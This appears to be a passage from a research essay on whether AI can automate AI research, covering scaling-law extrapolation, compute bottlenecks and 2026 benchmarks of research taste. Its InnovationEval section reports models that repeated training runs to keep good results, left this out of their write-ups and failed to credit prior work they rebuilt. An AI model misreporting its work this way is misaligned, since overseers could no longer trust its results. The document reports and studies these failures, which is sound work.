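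His example suggests that AI is good at the early part of such learning and weaker at the later part. In August 2026, he estimated that after an hour on a large, unfamiliar codebase, a model could understand it about as well as a person who had worked on it for a few weeks, but not as well as someone who had worked on it for two years. He thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, would have learned only about as much in an hour as a person would in a day. The people who decide what goes into a frontier-scale run usually have years of experience, so they are more like the person with two years in the codebase than the one with a few weeks.

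## Can small or simulated experiments stand in for large ones?

Greenblatt thinks developers can learn from more than a few very large training runs. He told Patel that AI could improve the science of predicting large runs, and that developers can always train smaller models and fit in more rounds. Lin and colleagues trained a model mostly on predicted results. These approaches depend on how well small or simulated experiments predict the results of large ones.

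### Extending the curve

The usual way to predict a large run is to fit a scaling law to a series of smaller ones. A common form is

L = E + a / Cᵇ

where L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers choose a and b to match the runs they have already done, and then read off the loss for a larger C.

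Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted such a curve to small Transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. They took the floor, E, to be 1.9 and found b to be 0.093. With 10¹⁵ operations, a model like theirs reaches a loss of about 5.3, or 3.4 above the floor. Each tenfold increase in operations multiplies that excess by about 0.81. The curve therefore gives a loss of 4.6 at 10¹⁶ operations and 2.7 at 10²², roughly the size of a large run in 2023.

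Small errors in b matter a great deal when extrapolating this far. Another team using the same tokeniser found values between 0.092 and 0.106. If b were 0.106, a model could reach the loss of 2.7 with about a seventh of the computing power.

Developers limit this risk by scaling up in stages. They might train at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations, predict the loss at 10²², run that experiment, and refit the curve before going further. A loss well above the prediction may be a sign of a bug or a badly chosen setting.

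The best learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, changes with the size of the model, and searching for it at full size is too expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found the best rate at several small sizes and fitted a smooth function through them. Other developers rescale parts of the network so that the best rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider. Researchers call this hyperparameter transfer. If it fails, a good method can look bad at large scale because its settings are wrong. SGD, an older optimiser, long seemed much worse than its successor Adam for training Transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

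The best-known failure of extrapolation concerned scaling laws themselves. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that implied developers should use most of any extra computing power to train larger models and relatively little to train on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the discrepancy partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and to parameters that his team had left out of the count. The two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested, so experiments in that range would not have exposed the mistake. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, by the scale of 2023, a developer who followed Kaplan's recipe would have needed 3.7 times as much computing power as one who followed Hoffmann's.

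### When the small test picks the wrong method

A compute multiplier is how many times as much computing power the old method would need to match the new one. Suppose method A has a multiplier of 2 at every size. Method B has a multiplier of 0.8 at 10¹⁸ operations, so it is worse than the old method at that size, but its multiplier grows by a factor of 1.5 with every tenfold increase in operations.

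| Operations | Multiplier of A | Multiplier of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 0.8 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10²¹ | 2 | 2.7 |
| 10²² | 2 | 4.1 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 9.1 |

A developer who tests only at 10¹⁸ operations will choose A and discard B. Following Hugging Face's rule that a change that hurts a small model is safe to discard would lead to the same choice. But B overtakes A just below 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and at 10²⁴ it is more than four times as efficient as A.

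Hugging Face's standard $600 test uses about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, using the rule of thumb of six per parameter per token. B is ahead at that scale, but only by 2.1 to 2. On the curve for small Transformers, that lead would lower the loss by about 0.007, while repeated runs of a 300-million-parameter model varied by 0.008. With that much noise, B would win a single comparison about three times in four, and its lead would look trivial.

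B's trend is much more informative than any one of its results. At the same price per operation, runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations would cost less than $250 in total per method and would show B's multiplier rising from 0.8 to 1.8. The developer would still have to guess how fast it keeps rising, if at all. If the multiplier grew by a factor of only 1.3 per tenfold increase in operations after 10²⁰, it would reach about 5.1 at 10²⁴ instead of 9.1. If it levelled off after 10²¹, it would stay at 2.7. Only larger runs can distinguish these cases, although an AI system that had seen many such curves might guess better than a person.

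### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues asked whether real improvements behave more like A or B. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that training methods improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a developer in 2023 could match a 2012 model with 1/22,000 of the computing power.

The researchers changed components of a small modern Transformer back to older versions and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Improvements in machine learning do stack, as Greenblatt argued, but in this case the combined gain was far below the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate gains would have given.

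They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When the researchers extended the curves to the scale of 2023, moving from an LSTM to a Transformer that followed Kaplan's recipe gave a 352-fold gain in efficiency. Correcting the recipe multiplied that by the factor of 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the new network and the corrected recipe together account for 88% of the combined gain.

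Those large factors are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, so they also rely on small experiments to predict results at larger scales. The two improvements still account for most of the total if the difference in slope between the networks is 25% larger or smaller. But the researchers didn't test better training data, which may have contributed a lot, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's.

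The results are fairly reassuring about routine decisions. Undoing several of the changes made to Transformers since 2017 barely altered the slope of the curve, so a small test would have valued those changes about right. A small test would also have favored the Transformer over the LSTM, though it would have greatly underestimated the Transformer's advantage at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that, like B, hurt small models and help large ones, but they don't identify a new design that did so. Their method was unlikely to find one, because they studied improvements that researchers had adopted, which leaves out any idea dropped after a disappointing small test.

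### Predicting results without running the experiment

An experienced researcher can often guess how an experiment will turn out. A research world model is a language model that also makes such predictions, estimating the gain from a proposed change before anyone runs the experiment.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict the results of 2,653 experiments from nine research setups. The experiments had used 171,862 H100-hours, worth about $344,000 at $2 an hour. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a description of a setup and a proposed change, and asked it to predict the gain. They scored its predictions with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes matches the measured order exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

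Claude's average correlation across five setups was 0.51 with no past results to read, and 0.77 with records of other experiments from the same setup. In the more interesting test for large runs, Claude saw records only from other setups, which raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 on five pretraining setups. The records also helped Claude pick three of 16 changes to run. The gain it missed by not picking the best change fell by about half on average, though the records didn't help on one setup.

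In this study, giving models records of past results improved their rankings of changes more than using a better model or more thinking did. On one setup, the weakest of 13 language models with these records ranked changes slightly better than the strongest model without them. Telling Claude to think much harder raised its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records without the extra thinking raised it to 0.89.

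In one of the tests, a simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past experiments predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve a small model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036 bits per byte. Claude, without any records of past experiments, predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035. Recognising when an old result doesn't apply is a large part of research taste, and language models seem to have some of it already.

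Lin and colleagues used a predictor of this kind to supply the rewards for training a model to propose changes to small language models. With GPT-6 Sol as the predictor and only 200 real experiments, the data and training together cost about $56,000.

Given two proposals for the same task, the predictor picked the better one only 61% to 69% of the time. Running each proposal once and comparing the results is about as accurate when the true difference between them is half the normal variation between runs. The predictor was still accurate enough for training because many of its errors cancelled out over thousands of proposals.

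The predictor's errors stop cancelling out if the model in training learns to exploit them. When Lin and colleagues gave the predictor the same 100 records throughout, its accuracy fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than chance. One cause was a change to how much text NanoChat, the same small model, processes per update. The predictor had no record of this change and overrated it, and the share of NanoChat proposals that used it rose from about 30% to 79%. In the main experiment, the researchers paused three times to run proposals that the predictor rated highly and added the results to its records. The NanoChat change made the model worse in five of its first seven tests. The predictor then rated the change lower, and the share of proposals that used it fell to 8%.

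The choice of experiments mattered too. With the same number of real runs, testing highly rated proposals led to an average gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 10.8 for random ones. The trained model's average proposal still made NanoChat slightly worse.

This method would be hard to use for frontier-scale runs. The largest model in the final tests had 486 million parameters, and the predictor stayed reliable only because the researchers kept checking it against real runs of similar size. At frontier scale, two hundred such runs at $100 million each would cost $20 billion. The alternative is to give the predictor records from small runs and use it to predict the results of large ones. Wang and colleagues showed that records help across different setups, but their pretraining setups all had between 100 and 200 million parameters. These results don't show whether a predictor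 would have spotted method B.

### Smaller models, more rounds

A developer can also replace its largest runs with several smaller ones, such as ten $10 million runs instead of one $100 million run, and learn from each before starting the next. Greenblatt described this as accepting a one-time loss of performance in exchange for faster learning.

On the curve for small Transformers, a tenfold cut in computing power raises the reducible part of the loss by about 24%, which isn't trivial. The time needed to make that up depends on how fast methods improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that range from a threefold gain in efficiency each year for pretraining alone to a tenfold gain for the whole training process. A developer would need about two years to recover a factor of ten at the slower rate and one year at the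 faster rate, but could recover sooner if the extra rounds sped up its research.

But smaller models may benefit less from new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach's team that pretraining efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. A company that kept its experiments small to learn faster could learn mostly about methods like A.

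Greenblatt thinks developers already make this trade to some extent. He reasoned that if models had grown as much as people expected, they should have become much more expensive to run. He remembered the price of a million output tokens as about $30 for GPT-4 and $50 for Mythos, Anthropic's far more capable model from 2026. But OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $60 per million output tokens, and $30 was the price for input. The price of output therefore fell slightly, which fits his argument even better.

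Prices are weak evidence about size, though, because they also depend on profit margins and chip costs, and many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Greenblatt added that reinforcement learning benefits more from small models, which is another reason for modest growth.

Ten rounds instead of one would greatly help anyone who learns by studying each run in detail. It would help reinforcement learning much less, because an update with 512 attempts would still cost $5.1 billion at $10 million an attempt.

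### Learning from experiments at work

An AI system that does research for its developer will run many experiments that the developer wanted anyway, so it can train on their results without running extra experiments. Greenblatt imagines GPT-7.5 training on experiments of different sizes: complete training runs of GPT-2-sized models, short fine-tuning runs on a model as large as GPT-6, and a few experiments at full size. The fine-tuning runs use a large model without the compute needed to pretrain it, but they can't test changes to pretraining.

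A developer can reinforce the original attempt without running more experiments. This is less reliable than turning the experiment into an environment and scoring new attempts, because the model that tested the method has usually changed by the time the developer knows whether the method worked.

There could be a lot of this material. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research computing in 2024, excluding final training runs. If a tenth of that had paid for experiments at $1 million each, the company would have had 450 results, many more than the 13 models in its published record of pretraining loss. That might be enough to adjust a model that had already learned on small tasks, or to check a predictor's accuracy, but it isn't enough to train a model from scratch with reinforcement learning.

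A company's records are a biased sample, because the company only runs experiments that somebody thought promising. The records contain no results for an optimiser that everyone dismissed, so they can't correct a prejudice that the whole company shares. Some experiments also succeed partly by luck, and rewarding only the successes would reward that luck. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions and results of experiments that brought no improvement, which would help with the luck but not with the ideas nobody tried. To test some of those ideas, a developer could set aside part of its budget for experiments that its model or its staff expect to fail. This would be easy to justify at $600 per experiment but not at $100 million.

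### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Economists ask more broadly how much faster a company would progress if AI suddenly gave it vastly more research labour but it had no more chips. The answer determines whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. Progress could keep accelerating if researchers can replace computing power by designing better experiments, but not if every advance needs its share of large runs.

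Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. It concludes that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with this 900-fold increase in labour.

How tight would it be? Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out a standard economic formula for this:

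Y = (½ K^ρ + ½ H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is computing power, H is research labour and Y is the pace of progress, and all three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, adding labour without adding computing power can never raise Y above 2^(−1/ρ). Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when this ceiling exists. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power without limit.

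Researchers at Epoch AI pointed out that σ is about 0.7 in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold. Davidson finds that implausibly low, because factories don't get workers a thousand times as fast and because more efficient training methods let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times the current pace or higher, with no ceiling at all if ρ is 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could match the effect of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

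In a comment on Davidson's essay, Greenblatt wrote that computing power for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by only three or four. He argued that if each were nearly useless without the other, companies would by now have far more chips than their staff could use well, and adding researchers should bring enormous gains.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on staff, wages, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more computing power per employee. If computing power is the input that matters, this looks like substitution of computing power for researchers, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

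They then assumed that research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The table shows what Davidson's formula gives for both estimates and for the other values of σ.

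| Source of the estimate | σ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, any computing power | 2.58 | No limit |
| Whitfill and Wu, any computing power, adjusted prices | 0.89 | About 325 times |
| Davidson, lower end of his range | 0.83 | 32 times |
| American manufacturing, as Epoch AI used it | 0.7 | About 6 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments only | About 0 | No faster |

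The second row comes from a check in which Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. That change moves σ below 1, which in theory rules out unlimited acceleration. But a ceiling of 325 times the current pace would hardly matter in the early years.

The last row rests on very little data. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no real record of how much computing power went to research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is a poor basis for estimating the effect of changing it. The one-third assumption also conflicts with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and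 Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent economic model, leaves bottlenecks in experimental computing to future research.

Davidson objects to the near-frontier assumption on historical grounds. Over the past ten years, the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell. He argues that if those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in methods should have slowed, and it didn't. Gundlach's results weaken this objection. If most of the measured progress came from two improvements that became more valuable as runs grew, efficiency could have kept rising even if researchers were making discoveries more slowly.

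Whitfill and Wu's model also has a term for extrapolation. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the frontier size as from a full one, the same chips give them a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this multiplier as fixed, in which case it doesn't affect whether an explosion is possible. But AI that predicted large runs better than people do would raise it. If AI could get the same information from runs a tenth as large as researchers need today, a developer would get ten times as many near-frontier experiments from the same chips. Progress could then be up to ten times as fast, even under the most pessimistic estimate in the table.

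## Does skill on measurable tasks carry over to research judgement?

Predicting a large run from small ones takes research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and interpreting the results. *TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt to measure this skill in language models, explains that taste matters for automation because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same computing power. But developers can't easily train taste directly, because a program can score the loss an experiment reached but not whether the experiment was worth running. Greenblatt's fourth premise implies that models will acquire taste anyway, by practising on tasks a program can score.

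Greenblatt told Patel he expects the transfer from measurable tasks to research judgement to be "pretty good, but not amazing". He imagines AI that is far better than any person at work with quick feedback, such as writing kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chips), and about as good as people at the rest of research. In August 2026 he thought models could already match mediocre machine learning researchers, though he added that mediocre researchers aren't much help. Patel doubts that the skill carries over to work that nobody can package with a test. He said diagnosing problems in a large training run seems to depend on the taste of extremely few people. Greenblatt replied with a rumour that Google DeepMind's training improved after Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, joined and found several bugs because he knew where to look.

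Greenblatt and Patel would both expect a model to do better on measured tasks than on open-ended ones, so a gap between the two at any one moment does little to show who is right. But they would expect different trends across new models. Greenblatt would expect each new model to improve at both kinds of work, with open-ended work some way behind, whereas Patel would expect scores on measured tasks to keep climbing while open-ended work improves slowly or hardly at all.

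Four studies from 2026 provide evidence on this. They all tested finished models without training any, so they can show whether the two kinds of skill rise together, but not whether practice at one improves the other.

### Choosing experiments for a known score

The most favourable result for AI comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark designed to separate taste from programming skill. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and interprets the results. Claude Opus 4.8 always acts as the Coder, which writes the code and runs the experiments on one H100. A monitoring system checks each request first, so that the Researcher can't leave the research decisions to the Coder. An attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

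Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret, but they published one they had decided not to use. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The Coder then trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's loss averaged equally across the languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating all the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher has to judge how much repetition is worthwhile, which pages are junk, and which experiments would answer these questions within 40 hours.

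Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand, but didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models, and the best attempt became the baseline.

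Here the compute multiplier compares researchers instead of training methods. If the best expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six attempts per task. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03 and Opus 4.8 had 0.84. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so its result covers seven. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

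The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But the models' final scores relative to the experts', ignoring computing power, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Part of the difference may arise because progress slows during an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the rest. A model that reaches 95% of that score after 40 hours gets a multiplier of 0.25, because the expert got there in a quarter of the time. A model that reaches 100% in the same 40 hours gets a multiplier of 1, so a gain of about 5% in the score quadruples the multiplier. The three-month doubling therefore doesn't mean that the models' results become twice as good every three months.

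### Is that taste, or tuning?

A sceptic could say that TasteVal measures how well a model optimises a number, and that this is the easy part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. Their definition of taste includes choosing the problem, but they chose all the problems themselves. Every task also has a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute.

They also checked how original the work was by having another model, Claude Fable 5.0, search the literature and sort 540 of the final submissions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined known components, modified a component or invented one. None contained an invented component, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The better attempts mostly combined known components. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned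 recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% contained a modified component. Trying to invent a component may not be worthwhile, for people or for AI, on a fixed problem with forty GPU-hours.

The models could also win with poor scientific habits. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much identical runs varied, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, yet its multiplier was 1.68. Skipping these repeats probably does little harm on tasks designed to have low noise, but it would be more dangerous where results are noisy and mistakes are expensive.

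The best test of the sceptic's objection is a variation in which Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation data and the scoring program from four of the tasks and told the model only that a hidden score existed. They tried this with an older model and a newer one.

| Compute multiplier on four tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5.0 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score visible | 0.14 | 1.12 | 8-fold |
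| Score hidden | 0.057 | 0.54 | 9-fold |

Hiding the score reduced each model's multiplier by roughly half or a little more. But the newer model's advantage was about as large without the score as with it, as Greenblatt would expect and Patel would not. Both models sensibly built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly held back some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

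This is only modest support for Greenblatt. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Jaffe and Sherburn also didn't want success to depend on luck, so they kept the descriptions clear enough for a model to reasonably guess what they were measuring. Someone choosing a new research direction has much less guidance.

Models have improved more slowly at a related skill, predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments based on earlier attempts. As a baseline, they guessed that each experiment would score the same as the one before. The models had closed half the gap between the baseline's average error and the lowest average error that random variation allows. At the current rate, they would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

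*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests the choice between whole projects, which is closer to what TasteVal leaves out. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, while another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the sampling error is about five points, so Fable 5 was probably only a little better than chance. The test can't show whether the researchers or the model chose better, because nobody carried out the proposals.

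*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar division in a November 2026 test in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Inventing a training method

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, the model also has a set measure to improve, but it is supposed to do so with a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task as rediscovering a recent paper's achievement without having seen the paper. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which was trained on the paper, 3,000 GPU-hours each, or about $6,000 of computing at $2 an hour. The models had no internet access and had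 to develop a training method that beat a strong existing one.

Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of its gain came from repeated runs that had nothing to do with the method. After allowing for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 found no real improvement.

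Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good results. The best of ten identical runs is on average about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, so keeping only the good results can make a useless method look helpful. Both models' transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its repeats out of its report. Both also described their mechanisms at length as if they were new and important, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Most of this was misleading by omission rather than false, but a developer would still have to check every result by hand, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

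Epoch AI has since tried newer models, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the full text of the paper.

The models already had the insight in these later attempts, so the attempts no longer test invention. But the models still couldn't reproduce the full gain, which fits Greenblatt's worry that AI lacks good intuitions about experiments.

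The human standard was also far higher than in TasteVal. Epoch AI compared the models with a successful, published method, and there is no record of how many other ideas researchers tried and dropped in the same period. Most people given 3,000 GPU-hours and told to invent a training method would probably fail too. The 15% is therefore good evidence that these models can't reliably produce innovations on demand, but it doesn't show that they are worse at it than a typical researcher.

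### An open question and six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also removed the set measure. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made them public. Each group wrote down its paper's central question without hinting at an answer, an AI agent wrote a paper trying to answer it, and members of the group reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The questions were how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect that a model for tables of data has been given data unlike its training data.

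Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. It had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, additional money for GPUs, and web access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1.

The agents' literature reviews impressed the original researchers, and their early hypotheses resembled the ones those researchers had begun with. The agents also handled all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of GPU experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

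The agents went wrong when a hypothesis seemed to fail. They rejected their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then moved to less interesting ones. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent dismissed six approaches in its first 14 hours, stopped looking for alternatives with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no good detector existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

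Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. This fits Christiano's view that faults are easier to recognise than to avoid. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, both bad, so they couldn't tell whether the AI reviewer was recognising poor quality or would have rejected any paper.

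Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the team's leaders acknowledge that they are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But several of the faults are not matters of taste. For example, both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, and the logs record how soon the agents stopped exploring.

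### The work of a research organisation

Epoch AI ran a broader test, giving models work that its own staff do. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which tested those two newer models and four others. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious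 weakness in a system that has to judge its own research.

Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Skill on measured tasks was therefore a poor guide to which model would do better work. The trend is also unclear. If the two rounds are comparable, the Fable series improved by 17 points in about a month while the GPT series didn't improve. Greenblatt could cite the Fable series' improvement, and Patel could cite the GPT series' lack of it.

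### Why do the results differ?

Opus 4.8 gives the clearest comparison, because several groups used it. In TasteVal it came close to the best human experts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) summarises a study in which agents running on Opus 4.8 beat human researchers' ideas for reducing bad behaviour in AI models. Public benchmarks already measured those failures. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model an open question, it wrote two papers that experts firmly rejected. Since the model was the same, the difference in results must come from the work, the software or the standard of comparison.

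Measurable tasks and open-ended research require different skills. When a model chooses experiments to improve a set score, a poor choice soon produces a poor score, and the model can try something else. Inventing a method is harder because even a good new idea may need a lot of adjustment before it scores better than a well-tuned old one. An open-ended project has no score unless the researcher designs a test that produces one. The researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question, how much of it is enough, and when a failed experiment means that the idea is wrong rather than the test. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study made most of their serious mistakes in these decisions.

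The standards also rise across the studies, and the newest models haven't taken every test.

| Study | What the AI received | Human standard | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn | A problem and a score | Best of two or more experts with 40 GPU-hours | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra |
| InnovationEval, by Owen and Bye | A problem, a score and a strong baseline | A successful published method | GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5; later GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which probably knew the answer |
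| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | A paper fit for a leading conference | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Epoch AI's staff work, by Hong | An assignment from the office | Work that Epoch AI would accept from an employee | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |

How much the failures matter for automated AI research depends on how much of that research is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. The failures would matter less if Greenblatt is right that machine learning is a shallow field, in which most progress comes from improving measurable results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of Kirgis's team, takes the opposite view. It accepts that AI can speed up narrow work such as making models more efficient, but argues that the remaining work would then limit the overall pace. If AI did half of the research a hundred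 times as fast and the other half took as long as it does today, research overall would go only about twice as fast.

### Would better software rescue the agents?

A reader of that essay objected that the experiment had tested a model together with OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. Keeping track of time, deciding when to stop exploring and knowing when to ask for criticism could all depend on that software. If so, the same model might produce acceptable papers with better software. Two thirds of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed also thought that software limitations might explain a failed run. A bug in OpenClaw forced the researchers to reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and the agents lost some of their working context at each reset.

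To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about data tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. In a clear improvement, this agent found a dataset with real changes instead of relying on artificial ones. But its experiments were too small to support its conclusions, and it contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in a little over two days and leaving almost nothing for writing the paper. After some early trials, the researchers had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw setup. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none addressed the main problems.

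Jaffe and Sherburn got somewhat better results by changing the software around Opus 5.0. While an experiment was running, the model had to keep thinking until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment. Both habits could have helped the agents that gave up on ideas after five hours. The model's compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and the cost rose by 53%, but the 95% interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no improvement. The tasks also had a visible score, which makes it easy to check whether a prediction was right.

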